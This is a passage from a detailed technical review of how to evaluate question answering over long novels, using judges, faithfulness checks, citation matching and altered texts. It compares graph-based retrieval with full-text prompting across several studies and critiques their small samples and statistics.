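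Word overlap may work better on longer texts. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) found that ROUGE scores for summaries followed human ratings of factual accuracy more closely than BERTScore did. It attributes this to overlap capturing names and places that recur throughout a story.

### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that decides whether the system's answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. It can accept "chamomile" and reject "peppermint". It would probably also accept the tea with honey, unless instructed to reject additions.

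Du and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for their test on 103 novels, and labelled 100 answers by hand to check it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.92. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases in which judge and human agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. For example, if both mark 60% of the answers as correct, pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A kappa of 0.92 then means that they agree on about 96 of the 100 answers.

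This is very good agreement, but the team had confirmed the reference answers to all 100 questions beforehand. In a separate sample of 100 questions and answers from the same collection, 5 were not fully correct, and a judge that relies on a wrong reference can mark a right answer wrong. The result doesn't contradict the much lower numbers from LiteraryQA, because kappa here measures agreement on single answers, while tau measures agreement on the order of seven models. That order can change easily when the models' scores are close.

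Giving the judge a summary of the book helps because a question can have several good answers, and the reference answers may include only one or two of them. But a summary leaves out most of a novel, so the judge can't use it to check small details like the honey.

### Checking each claim against the book

Faithfulness can be measured directly by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one against the supplied text:

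faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The honey answer contains two claims, that Peter's mother gives him camomile tea and that the tea has honey in it. The book supports one of them, so the score is 0.5.

Sui, He and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, note that accuracy doesn't show whether the search found the wrong facts or the model made something up. They therefore ask for paragraph-long answers and split them into claims. However, the methods they use, FActScore and SAFE, check claims against outside sources such as Wikipedia, so these methods would count "Friday" as correct even for the altered edition in which Crusoe names his companion Thursday.

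Testers also have to decide what counts as support. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) instructs its judge to accept paraphrases and reasonable inferences from a novel, and to separate facts that are missing from the text, such as the honey, from wrong names or numbers and wrong relations. Careful people can still disagree about which inferences are reasonable, and might well do so if the answer had said that Peter's mother was worried about him.

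For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read one or more of 26 novels from 2023 and 2024, which were too new for the models to have memorised. These readers checked 3,158 claims from model-written summaries and labelled each one faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. The work took about 11 hours per book and cost $5,200 in total. The readers labelled 78% of GPT-4's claims faithful, and including the partly supported ones raises the figure to 94%.

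About half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute. In one summary, for example, a character confronts another over a stolen manuscript, and a checker can reject this only by knowing that no such scene occurs anywhere in the novel. The honey is hard to refute for the same reason, since *Peter Rabbit* contains no sentence stating that the tea was plain.

Kim and colleagues then tried to automate the check on 723 claims, 69 of them unfaithful. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, reached an F1 of only 58.2 out of 100 at finding the unfaithful claims. A checker that flags 69 claims and is right about 40 of them would score about the same. That model dates from early 2024 and current ones are much stronger, so the number is probably out of date. Giving the checker the whole book worked better than giving it retrieved passages, and both worked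 better than giving it the short quotations human readers had picked out. This suggests that a checker needs the surrounding text.

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models check claims less accurately as the input gets longer, and that accuracy also depends on where the evidence appears in the prompt. A model that checks an answer against a whole novel has much the same task as the model that wrote the answer, so it may overlook the same passages. Supplying the relations between the characters along with the text can help, as it did for claim-based scores in the work on narrative summaries.

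Ready-made software such as RAGAs also uses a language model to score faithfulness, and it doesn't need a reference answer. In *Beyond the Metrics*, Draetta, Stranisci and colleagues (2025) warn that such scores are only as reliable as the model used, which may know little about obscure writers. They recommend human checks at every stage of a graph pipeline. In their test with 15 questions about literature, the first stage found 69% of the relevant items in the questions, but only 47% of the items it extracted were correct. A score for the final answer wouldn't show that these errors came from the first stage.

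### Checking quotations word for word

A program can check quotations without a judge. Lin asks the reader for evidence along with its answer. The evidence passes only if every fragment of eight or more Chinese characters appears verbatim in the chapters that the question requires. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it does not test relevance. The honey answer would still pass if it quoted the sentence about Mr McGregor's scarecrow. The check also fails an otherwise sound citation if one phrase is altered.

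Lin used this check in a preliminary test with 104 questions about *Dream of the Red Chamber*, each with a two-part answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, answered the questions. A second model judged each part of the answer with the full text of the relevant chapters in its prompt.

| Condition | Judged right | Answers with a verdict | Judged right if missing verdicts count as wrong | Fully verbatim citations |
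|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 44.1% | 59 of 104 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Long-context | 91.5% | 71 of 104 | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Passage retrieval | 86.8% | 68 of 104 | 56.7% | 50.0% |

The long-context model received only the chapters each question required, not all 120, so this was a much easier task than full-context prompting. The passage search was also simpler than usual. It matched pairs of written characters instead of embeddings and supplied five passages of up to 2,000 characters.

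Many verdicts are missing because the judge used up its output allowance reasoning about long evidence, so the questions without a verdict are probably not typical of the rest. Even when Lin submitted the reference answers, the judge returned a verdict on only 69. In a 10-question pilot, this judge's kappa was between 0.41 and 0.78, well below the 0.92 for GPT-4o on English and Chinese novels.

The closed-book result is the most informative. The model gave many right answers from memory, but no fully verbatim citations to check them against. The gap between the other two conditions is small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Their verdicts differed on nine of the 59 questions where both had one. Lin later tested the graph system on 120 other questions.

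The citation rates reflect the prompt as much as the model. The prompts in this test contained two worked examples of how to quote. In an earlier run on 46 questions without such examples, only 10.9% of the long-context model's citations and 6.5% of those produced with passage retrieval were fully verbatim. More than half of the failed citations in the main test mixed exact wording with paraphrase, so a failure often means that the model reworded real evidence rather than invented it.

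Strict word matching can badly undercount correct answers. When Lin's matching rule is applied to the same answers, the long-context model scores only 23.1%, far below its 62.5% score when every missing verdict is counted as wrong. The reference answers are an expert's paraphrases, and only 10 of the 104 can be assembled from the novel's own words.

### Requiring the right answer and the right lines

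Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, check whether the cited evidence is the relevant evidence. They number the lines of the text and ask the reader for an answer and the numbers of all the lines that support it. The joint score counts a response only if the answer is right and the citation includes every line on the testers' list.

One way to test faithfulness is to require both the correct answer and the line of text that supports it. In one example, the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a salt cod dish, and line 1,284 says that Stuart has been vegan for years. A model that answers "Stuart" but cites a different line fails, although a test of the answer alone would accept it. Models often score far lower when both are required than they do on plain accuracy.

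Combined with evidence coverage, this score helps locate an error. If line 1,284 never reached the reader, the search failed. If the line was in the prompt but the reader didn't cite it, the problem is in the reader.

Even a perfect joint score doesn't prove that the whole answer came from the text. Line 1,284 doesn't mention that brandade contains fish, so the model has to know this from training. In a stricter version of the test, Banerjee and colleagues add a line saying the dish is made with salted cod and require the reader to cite both lines.

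The rule can also be too harsh or too lenient. A novel may state the same fact in several places, and a reader that cites a good passage missing from the testers' list will fail. But the scoring rule for their questions about news articles has no penalty for extra lines, so a reader could improve its evidence score by citing half the text. The score also works on whole lines, so it misses the honey as long as the answer cites the sentence about the tea.

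### Changing the text

The remaining tests change what the reader receives and look at what happens to the answer.

To test refusal, a tester could delete the tea from *Peter Rabbit* and ask the same question. The system should now reply that the answer isn't in the text. If it still answers "camomile tea with honey", it is relying on memory or guessing.

A refusal test should report both the share of unanswerable questions that the system refuses and the share of answerable ones that it refuses by mistake. A single overall score can hide mistaken refusals. If 24 of 100 questions are unanswerable, a system that refuses every question scores 24%. Banerjee and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in their own results, where passage retrieval refused too often and so gained credit on the unanswerable questions.

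In an altered-text test, the tester changes a fact in the book, as in the Thursday edition of *Robinson Crusoe*. Banerjee and colleagues insert a line saying that falafel contains minced lamb, from which a faithful reader should conclude that a vegan character cannot eat falafel. These tests clearly separate the text from the model's memory, but they are artificial. A model might treat the inserted line as a mistake, and a user might want it to say so. A fair scoring rule would accept an answer that reports what the text says and adds that it seems wrong.

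The closed-book control removes the text to show how much a model can answer from memory. After Du and colleagues filtered out the memorised questions, the best closed-book score on the rest was 11.7%. Memory can therefore explain little of a high score on their test, but it could explain much more in Lin's case, where the closed-book score was 44.1%.

Testing a model without the book can miss some of its reliance on memory, because a passage in the prompt can trigger recall of details that the question alone did not. New novels, like those Kim and colleagues used, avoid most of this problem until developers train new models on them.

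## What happened when graph retrieval and the full book were tried on the same questions?

The closest to a direct test on whole novels is Zhang and Marfurt's own evaluation of GroundedKG-RAG. The graph and the full text performed about the same, but the test is too small to show that they are equally good. In tests on other texts, GraphRAG did worse than the full text every time, while some systems that use a graph to find original passages did better.

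### Three books and 89 questions

Zhang and Marfurt asked about 30 questions on each of three books from NarrativeQA. Their percentages are consistent with 30 questions each for *Peter Rabbit* and *Robinson Crusoe* and 29 for *The Phantom of the Opera*. They used gpt-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, to answer the questions. They also tried the full-size GPT-5, saw no big difference in the answers and continued with the small model.

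The graph condition used the best-scoring AMR-based setting. GraphRAG calls a language model so often that Zhang and Marfurt ran it only on *Peter Rabbit*. All scores are out of 100.

| Book | Condition | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Exact match | Sequence match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peter Rabbit* | Closed-book | 49 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| | Full text | 59 | 32 | 13 | 16 |
| | GraphRAG | 63 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
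| | GroundedKG-RAG | 62 | 34 | 16 | 23 |
| *The Phantom of the Opera* | Closed-book | 49 | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| | Full text | 62 | 36 | 34 | 37 |
| | GroundedKG-RAG | 56 | 36 | 34 | 37 |
| *Robinson Crusoe* | Closed-book | 25 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| | Full text | 55 | 31 | 36 | 36 |
| | GroundedKG-RAG | 46 | 30 | 40 | 43 |

### Does the experiment show parity?

Zhang and Marfurt conclude that their system performs on par with gpt-5-nano, which they generously call a state-of-the-art long-context model. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion.

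With 30 questions, one answer moves a score by about 3 points. The exact-match scores of 40 and 36 on *Robinson Crusoe* mean 12 right answers against 11. For a single score near 36%, the 95% margin is

1.96 · √(0.36 · 0.64 / 30) ≈ 0.17

or 17 points in either direction. Over all three books, the graph condition has 27 exact matches out of 89, the full text 25 and the closed-book model 14. Having some of the text clearly helps, but a difference of two answers says almost nothing about which way of supplying it is better.

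Both conditions used the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that margin suggests. The margin on the difference depends on how often one condition is right and the other wrong. If that happens on a fifth of the 89 questions, the margin is about 9 points, and graph retrieval could be anywhere from 7 points worse than the full text to 12 points better. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 300 questions.

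BERTScore is higher for the full text on both long books, by 6 points on *The Phantom of the Opera* and 9 on *Robinson Crusoe*. Zhang and Marfurt take this as a sign that the much larger graphs for these books are harder to search. BERTScore did a poor job of ranking models in the LiteraryQA study, so this isn't strong evidence either, but it is a reason not to call the result a tie.

Graph retrieval and the full book have ROUGE-L scores within 2 points of each other on every book, but ROUGE-L is clearly a blunt measure. *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reports an average ROUGE-L of only 0.20 between pairs of reference answers, although a model judge had graded both sets highly. Those answers were much longer than NarrativeQA's.

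The *Peter Rabbit* results add little. The closed-book model got five exact matches and the model with the full text got four, so having the book made no visible difference on this measure. The tale is also short for a test of long documents, at about 60 sentences, judging by the sentence numbers in Zhang and Marfurt's examples.

For the two long books, the search still returned about a third of the text. For *Robinson Crusoe*, that is some 40,000 words, or more than 50,000 tokens. The search probably returned so much because the node for a main character points to every sentence that mentions him, and the program passes them all on. So the experiment doesn't show that a few dozen well-chosen sentences can replace the full text of a novel.

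The comparison also doesn't test faithfulness, because none of the four measures uses the book. Zhang and Marfurt treat GraphRAG's low ROUGE-L, 8 against 34, as a sign that its answers are less grounded, but length alone could explain it. If a 48-word answer contains all of a two-word reference answer, its precision is 2/48 and its recall is 1, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.08, or 8 on the paper's scale. GraphRAG had as many exact matches as GroundedKG-RAG and a slightly higher BERTScore, so the paper's statement that GroundedKG-RAG beats GraphRAG on all measures is wrong.

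### Which design choices mattered

Zhang and Marfurt also ran ablations, tests that change one part of a system at a time. All but the last two rows are for *Peter Rabbit*.

| Version | Exact match | Sequence match | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version (AMR, 10 matches) | 16 | 23 | 62 | 34 |
| AMR, 5 matches | 13 | 20 | 58 | 34 |
| SRL, 5 matches | 10 | 16 | 52 | 30 |
| SRL, 5 matches, similarity filter | 10 | 13 | 51 | 25 |
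| Main version with similarity filter | 13 | 16 | 58 | 33 |
| Main version with averaged neighbours, β = 0.8 | 16 | 23 | 60 | 33 |
| Main version with weighted neighbours, β = 0.8 | 16 | 23 | 60 | 36 |
| Main version with weighted neighbours, β = 0.5 | 13 | 20 | 60 | 36 |
| *Robinson Crusoe*, main version | 40 | 43 | 46 | 30 |
| *Robinson Crusoe*, at least 2 matched nodes per sentence | 30 | 30 | 43 | 23 |

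With five matches each, AMR beats SRL by 6 points on BERTScore and 4 on ROUGE-L. Zhang and Marfurt attribute the gap to SRL giving every word in a phrase equal weight, so "Peter's father" can be closer to "Peter's mother" than to "the four little kids' father". AMR reduces both fathers to the concept "father", so they match.

Averaging in a node's neighbours changed up to half of the top ten search results, and the weighted version changed 10 to 20% of them. Neither clearly improved the answers, so the experiment gives no sign that the graph's edges help the search.

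The largest loss came from the filter that requires two matched nodes per sentence, which cut exact matches on *Robinson Crusoe* from 12 to 9. All these differences have the same large margins of error as the main result, though retrieving more text consistently did better than filtering it.

The ablations also weaken the main comparison on *Peter Rabbit*. The main version scores 62 on BERTScore and the full text scores 59, but the versions with five matches or a similarity filter score 58. Since Zhang and Marfurt compared these versions on the same questions, some of the main version's lead may come from choosing the version that scored best on them.

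### GraphRAG against the full text

Few other studies compare a graph system with the full text. Even Sumit and colleagues, who published a system in November 2026 for questions that span distant chapters of a book, did not compare it with GraphRAG or a long-context model. Most of the existing comparisons are side results in papers about something else, and none of those below used a leading model of late 2026 to answer the questions.

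Joshi, Shethia and colleagues (2026), in *SLIDERS*, built a system that extracts facts from documents into a database. As baselines, they ran GraphRAG and the full text with the same reader, GPT-4.1, on three sets of questions:

- FinanceBench has 150 questions, each about a single company filing of up to 363,000 tokens.
- Loong has questions about sets of roughly 11 financial, legal or academic documents, up to 300,000 tokens in total. Every document in the set matters for the answer.
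- Oolong, in the version they used, has texts of about 256,000 tokens made up of many separate items. The model has to classify the items and combine the results, for example by counting.

An older test, *GraphReader* (2024), used the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on much shorter texts, averaging 9,000 to 30,000 tokens. Three of its four question sets require combining several facts, and the fourth is a sample from NarrativeQA. The test includes GraphRAG and a new graph system, also called GraphReader.

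| Questions | GraphRAG | GraphReader | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 75.3 | – | 82.0 |
| Loong | 61.3 | – | 76.7 |
| Oolong | 22.0 | – | 45.6 |
| HotpotQA | 73.7 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.7 | 83.7 | 77.3 |
| MuSiQue | 46.5 | 59.0 | 52.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 52.0 | 65.0 | 63.5 |

GraphRAG scored 5 to 24 points below the full text on all seven sets. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GraphRAG because Joshi and colleagues built its graph with Qwen3-4B, a small model that may well have missed or garbled many relations. Oolong is also close to a worst case for any system that selects or summarises, because leaving out a single item can change the count. Still, on FinanceBench, where each question concerns just one document, the gap is ten questions out of 150.

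GraphReader has a language model condense each piece of the text into short facts and link them to key names and terms, which become the graph's nodes. To answer a question, the model makes a plan and starts from five nodes. It reads the facts there, opens the original text when a fact looks promising, takes notes and moves on to neighbouring nodes. Its prompt never exceeds 4,000 tokens.

GraphReader beat the full text on all four sets. On NarrativeQA it led by only 130 right answers to 127, but on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue it led by 6 to 7 points. Reading in several steps probably explains part of the lead, since ReadAgent, which picks pages from a list of short summaries and has no graph, also beat the full text on those two sets, by about 2 points. But choosing the right nodes also matters, because GraphReader's score on NarrativeQA fell from 65 to 53 when it had to pick them at random.

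GraphReader's most striking result is for texts of 128,000 tokens, where it answered 14 of 50 questions correctly (28%), against 8 (16%) for GPT-4 given the text directly. However, these texts were slightly too long for GPT-4's context window, so the testers kept only the beginning and may have cut some of the evidence. At 64,000 tokens, where the texts fit, GraphReader led by 30% to 22%.

### EnSI-RAG

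*EnSI-RAG* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores for a graph-like system tested against the full text. The system splits documents into passages that are each about one main entity, such as a single row of a financial table with its headings. A language model then extracts records from each passage. A record can state a property (the singer Franklin was born in Memphis), a relation (paper A cites paper B) or a topic that the passage covers. Each record links back to its passage, and the system also stores useful relations in the opposite direction.

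A model turns each question into a search plan with one or more steps. The program scores each record by how well its entity, type, category, field name and value match the step. The result of one step can become the starting point of the next. The reader, GPT-4.1, receives the matching records along with the original passages (up to 12 in the Loong test).

EnSI-RAG scored 84.6 on 177 Loong questions and 71.8 on 192 Oolong questions. GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 on Loong and 45.6 on Oolong when given the full text, but Meng and colleagues copied those baselines from Joshi and colleagues. Both teams used the same Oolong questions, but their Loong questions may be different samples, so Meng and colleagues present the baselines as a reference only. Each of Meng and colleagues' own scores comes from a single run.

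The 26-point lead on Oolong has little to do with graph search. For this test, the program retrieved all the records belonging to the text instead of searching by similarity. A model had already classified the items, with the task's definition and permitted labels in its prompt. GPT-4.1 with the full text had to classify everything and add it up in one step. The result shows that classifying items first and combining them afterwards works much better for this kind of task.

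The Loong result is more relevant to graphs, but EnSI-RAG's prompts there contain rules written for the test, such as which document labels an answer should use, and these can raise a score without improving the search. One worked example does show how links between records can help in finding the longest chain of citations among five papers. EnSI-RAG found all four links and returned the chain in the right order, while SLIDERS missed one link and dropped a paper. There is no full-text answer to the same question for comparison.

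Meng and colleagues also tested variations with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. On English financial questions, indexing single table rows scored 100, against 91.5 for whole tables. Supplying 5 passages scored 94, slightly more than 12 passages (92) or 15 (92.5). More text didn't help here as it did in Zhang and Marfurt's ablations, perhaps because a table row, unlike many sentences in a novel, can be understood on its own.

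### Novels that don't fit

*ComoRAG* (2025) tested HippoRAG 2, which finds original passages by a random walk over a graph, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. For comparison, the same model read the text directly, up to 128,000 tokens. F1 in this table measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Questions | Average length in tokens | HippoRAG 2 | Text up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
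| NarrativeQA, F1 | 58,000 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
| NarrativeQA, exact match | 58,000 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Classic novels, F1 | over 200,000 | 24.5 | 29.8 |
| Classic novels, exact match | over 200,000 | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Classic novels, multiple choice | over 200,000 | 60.3 | 30.6 |
| Detective novels, multiple choice | over 100,000 | 56.8 | 30.7 |

Full-context prompting does better than graph retrieval on F1 but worse on exact match for the same questions, which suggests that the two methods produced differently worded answers. Guessing on the four-option detective questions would give 25%, and full-context prompting does so badly on them that something other than reading probably went wrong. Du and colleagues saw some models stop following formatting instructions in long prompts, which could have happened here too. The cut-off also removed a large part of many of the novels.

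ComoRAG combines triples, summaries and a record of the plot. When it can't answer, it searches again, for up to five rounds. It beat the direct reader on every measure, with an F1 of 34.5 against 29.8 on the classic novels. Without the repeated searching and the notes it keeps between rounds, its F1 fell to 25.6, below the direct reader's. As with GraphReader, much of the advantage seems to come from searching in several steps.

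*Beyond Linear Context* (Fu, 2026) had a small model, qwen3.5:9b, answer 234 multiple-choice questions about 30 detective novels. Fu never gave the model a full novel, so the study offers only indirect evidence on how graph retrieval compares with the full book.

| What the reader received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| At most six passages, found with the help of a graph | 53.9% |
| Passages from ordinary retrieval | 51.7% |
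| A compressed version of the whole book | 51.3% |
| The last 50,000 characters of the book | 46.2% |
| The question and its options only | 40.2% |

The question-only score casts doubt on the previous test. This small model got 40% of the detective questions right with no text, while GPT-4o-mini got 31% on a sample from the same collection when given up to 128,000 tokens of the novel. The samples differ, but a model that used the text at all should have done better.

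Fu also shows how hard it is to establish a difference of a few points. The graph version correctly answered 47 questions that the last-50,000-characters version got wrong, and the reverse was true of 29. Taken alone, that result has a p-value of 0.05, but Fu had planned 15 such comparisons, and correcting for all of them raises the p-value to 0.76. None of the 15 was statistically significant after the correction. Fu also chose the graph version from five candidates while looking at these same novels. Zhang and Marfurt had barely a third as many questions and a much smaller difference to detect.

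### Long conversations

Chatbot developers face a similar choice. To remember months of conversation, a chatbot can reread the full transcript or search a graph made from it. Two common tests of this memory are LoCoMo, with conversations of about 16,000 tokens, and LongMemEval-S, with about 115,000 tokens per question.

MAGMA, a memory system that uses several graphs, scored 70.0% on LoCoMo against 48.1% for the full transcript, according to figures quoted in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). But the full-transcript score varies widely between papers. It is 33.4% in *MemORAI* (2026). In *Mnemis* (2026) it is 72.3% or 80.6%, depending on the type of model, and both are higher than MAGMA's score.

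Some of this variation comes from the rules. *Mnemis* leaves out a category of questions that can't be answered from the conversation and that a model should refuse to answer. Judges also differ in strictness. *Profile-Graph Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a strict judge that accepts "5/7/23" for "May 7, 2023" but rejects "around May 2023". Because the baseline can vary by 47 points between papers, a 22-point lead in one paper isn't good evidence that a graph beats the transcript.

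Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, make the same complaint about the field and ran a more controlled study. They didn't test the full transcript, but they varied what the answering model received from a graph. On LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o scored 0.892 when given five original chat sessions found through the graph, and 0.690 when given 20 of the graph's own descriptions instead. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the descriptions containing too little information. On this evidence, a graph works much better for finding the original text than for replacing it.

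## Does a graph find evidence that ordinary passage search misses?

Graph links help most clearly on questions that require connecting several facts. On questions about a single fact, graph systems do about as well as passage retrieval. They do better on questions about a changing story, but it is unclear how much of that lead comes from the graph, because the systems compared also differ in other ways.

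### Why links between passages should help

Suppose someone asks how the man in *Pride and Prejudice* who secretly paid to bring about Lydia's marriage first came to know her husband. The answer is in two letters. In one, Lydia's aunt reveals that Mr Darcy paid. In the other, 17 chapters earlier, Darcy explains that Wickham, Lydia's future husband, is the son of the Darcy family's estate manager.

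A passage search should find the aunt's letter but may miss Darcy's, which has nothing to do with Lydia. In a graph, Darcy and Wickham connect the two letters, just as Friday connects Crusoe to the man in the canoe.

But Darcy and Wickham also link to many other passages, and the program has to choose among them. If it ranks them by similarity to the question, it may miss Darcy's letter for the same reason passage search did.

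### Evidence from five novels

*RLM-on-KG* (Volpini and Raad, 2026) tested whether following links retrieves better evidence, using 519 questions about five novels, including *Pride and Prejudice* and *Moby-Dick*. The questions came from GraphRAG-Bench, which *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) introduced to test when graphs help. The benchmark's fiction part has 2,010 questions about 20 novels, and nearly half of the questions are about single facts.

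Their graph is very simple. A program cuts each novel into passages of up to 240 words and links each passage to the people, organisations and places it names. The graph doesn't record how two people are related, and it doesn't merge different names for the same person. Volpini and Raad compared four ways of searching:

- Passage search returns the 20 passages most similar to the question.
- One-step expansion starts from the 8 most similar passages, takes the names that occur in them and adds other passages with those names. It then ranks everything by similarity to the question.
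- Fixed-rule search starts from the names in the question and follows links for up to three steps.
- In model-guided search, Gemini 2.0 Flash decides which links to follow, over about ten rounds per question. The final ranking again uses similarity, with a small bonus for passages the model picked.

Precision here is the share of returned passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant passages that the search returned.

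| Search | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 27.6 | 72.0 | 38.4 |
| Fixed-rule search | 39.6 | 53.0 | 43.3 |
| One-step expansion | 41.5 | 55.6 | 45.4 |
| Model-guided search | 41.9 | 56.0 | 45.8 |

The two best graph methods beat passage search by about 7 points of F1, but only because they returned less irrelevant text. Their recall was lower, meaning they found less of the evidence than passage search did. Volpini and Raad take the F1 gain as proof of the "absolute necessity of graph navigation" for finding scattered evidence, but the lower recall suggests otherwise.

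The graph methods also appear to have returned shorter lists. Passage search returned 20 passages, of which about 5.5 were relevant. If that is 72% of the relevant passages, there were about 7.7 per question. One-step expansion found 55.6% of them, or about 4.3, with a precision of 41.5%, so it returned only about 10 passages in all. This is a rough calculation from averages, but a passage search limited to its 10 best results might well have included 4 relevant ones. Volpini and Raad did not test that, so the higher precision of one-step expansion may come from its shorter list and have little to do with the graph.

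The relevance labels are uncertain too. GraphRAG-Bench supplies evidence sentences that a language model helped to write, and in a sample of 170, none appeared word for word in the novels. Volpini and Raad therefore used the same embedding model as the search to find up to five passages similar to each sentence, and counted those passages as relevant. Some of the weaker matches were on the right topic but did not contain the evidence.

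Following more links did not reliably help. Fixed-rule search, which goes up to three steps, did worse than one-step expansion. Model-guided search did no better than one-step expansion when Gemini guided it, but scored 2.4 points higher when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. On one question, model-guided search visited 54 names and reached an F1 of 40, while both simpler graph methods reached 80 because the evidence was close to the starting point. On another, it followed characters' associates and shared locations and found eight relevant passages that fixed-rule search had missed.

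Volpini and Raad did not score any answers. The remaining tests do, and they can be sorted by the kind of question they ask.

### Single facts

Almost all of the 120 questions in Lin's final test on *Dream of the Red Chamber* are direct. Only 4 refer to someone indirectly, so that the system has to work out who is meant before it can answer. The comparison system, which has no graph, finds the place in the novel whose wording best matches the question and gives the reader a window of text around it.

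| Measure | Graph system | Text window | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by word matching | 73.3% | 67.5% | 8.3% |
| Right according to the model judge | 86.6% | 85.0% | 27.4% |
| Fully verbatim citations | 82.5% | 81.7% | – |

By word matching, the graph system got 88 answers right and the text window 81. They disagreed on 13 questions, with the graph system right on 10 of these and the window on 3. If neither system were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

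p = 2 · (1 + 13 + 78 + 286) / 2¹³ ≈ 0.092

The numbers in brackets count the ways 13 tosses can give 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads. A difference at least this large would therefore turn up by luck about once in eleven tests. Under the model judge, the disagreements split 7 to 6, which is no real evidence of a difference.

The graph system's reader also received more text, about 7,000 tokens compared with about 2,000 for the text window. Even if the lead is real, it may come from reading more of the book. Lin plans comparisons with ordinary embedding-based retrieval, GraphRAG, LightRAG and HippoRAG but has not yet run them.

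### Several linked facts

Komarov, Bondarenko and colleagues (2026) compared three graph systems with plain passage retrieval in *RAGU*, using three sets of questions with short factual answers. BioASQ contains biomedical questions. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, like the question about the county of Erik Hort's birthplace. RAGU, the team's own system, extracts entities first and allows relations only between those entities, then merges and summarises duplicates. All four systems used GPT-4o-mini to answer from the retrieved text, and a language model scored the answers for correctness.

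At first, HippoRAG 2 scored far higher than the other systems on everything, including BioASQ, where it scored 74.1 against 56.0 for RAGU and 55.3 for passage retrieval. But it was prompted to give a short answer, while the other systems' prompts produced long answers that matched the short reference answers poorly. Komarov and colleagues then prompted every system to give a single direct answer.

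| System, with short answers | BioASQ | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 71.7 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| LightRAG | 63.9 | 26.0 | 44.3 |
| RAGU | 72.9 | 40.1 | 58.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 72.4 | 54.4 | 63.5 |

The 19-point lead over passage retrieval on BioASQ shrank to less than one point. Any comparison in which systems use their own default prompts may be misleading, because the wording of the prompt can affect the results more than the search method does.

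On the other two sets, HippoRAG 2 still scored 18 and 10 points higher than passage retrieval. The short-answer prompt lowered passage retrieval's score on MuSiQue, but the gap was still about 15 points with the earlier prompts. These results are the best evidence here that following links finds facts that similarity search misses. They also fit the design of HippoRAG 2, which uses its graph to reach original passages that have little in common with the question.

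A graph alone is not enough, since LightRAG did worse than passage retrieval on all three sets. It is also unclear how far the result carries over to novels, where a main character links to much of the text. In Fu's test on detective novels, the graph version beat ordinary retrieval by only about 2 points.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wedge, Stutter and colleagues, 2026) tested harder questions, such as listing every battle of the first three Anglo-Dutch Wars with its victor. Its graph connects Wikipedia articles, sections and paragraphs through links Wikipedia's editors made. GPT-5.4 answered 510 questions three times under each condition, and the table gives the median results.

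| What the model could use | At least partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passage search | 18% | 10% |
| Passage search and graph tools | 40% | 26% |
| Memory only | 51% | 42% |

The graph tools more than doubled both the share of useful answers and the share of wrong ones. With passage search alone, the model mostly replied that it didn't know. The title's claim of reduced hallucinations is true compared with answering from memory, but not compared with passage search.

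Some of the gain probably comes from being able to open articles directly rather than from links between facts. With the graph tools, the model could look up an article by its title, see its section headings and read whole sections, whereas with passage search alone it could only run another search. Opening the article on a war obviously helps with a question about all its battles, and a program could offer that without a graph.

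### The order of events

A passage can be relevant but out of date if the story later changes or corrects the information in it, as with who jinxed Harry's broom.

Zhang and colleagues built ChronoQA to test such cases. It has 1,028 questions about 18 novels, scripts and children's stories. Most of the questions are about how characters develop or why events happen. Several language models wrote the questions with the full story in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini answered them using each retrieval system, and six other models graded the answers from 1 to 10.

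| System | Average grade |
|---|---|
| E2RAG, best version with a guessed answer | 6.40 |
| LightRAG, hybrid mode | 6.25 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 6.23 |
| E2RAG without a guessed answer | 6.13 |
| GraphRAG, whole-collection mode | 5.75 |
| Passage retrieval with a guessed answer | 5.55 |
| Passage retrieval | 5.39 |

All the graph systems in the table beat passage retrieval by 0.4 to 1 point, but the results don't support the usual explanations for why a graph helps. E2RAG keeps early and late mentions of a character separate, while LightRAG and GraphRAG merge them. Yet E2RAG did slightly worse than both until the model also guessed an answer before the search. Many of the stories are famous, so the guess may bring in what the model remembers of the plot.

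Longer chains of links did not help here either. The best version of E2RAG scored 6.40 with one step and between 6.30 and 6.36 with two, four or eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that further steps mainly bring in distant, irrelevant events.

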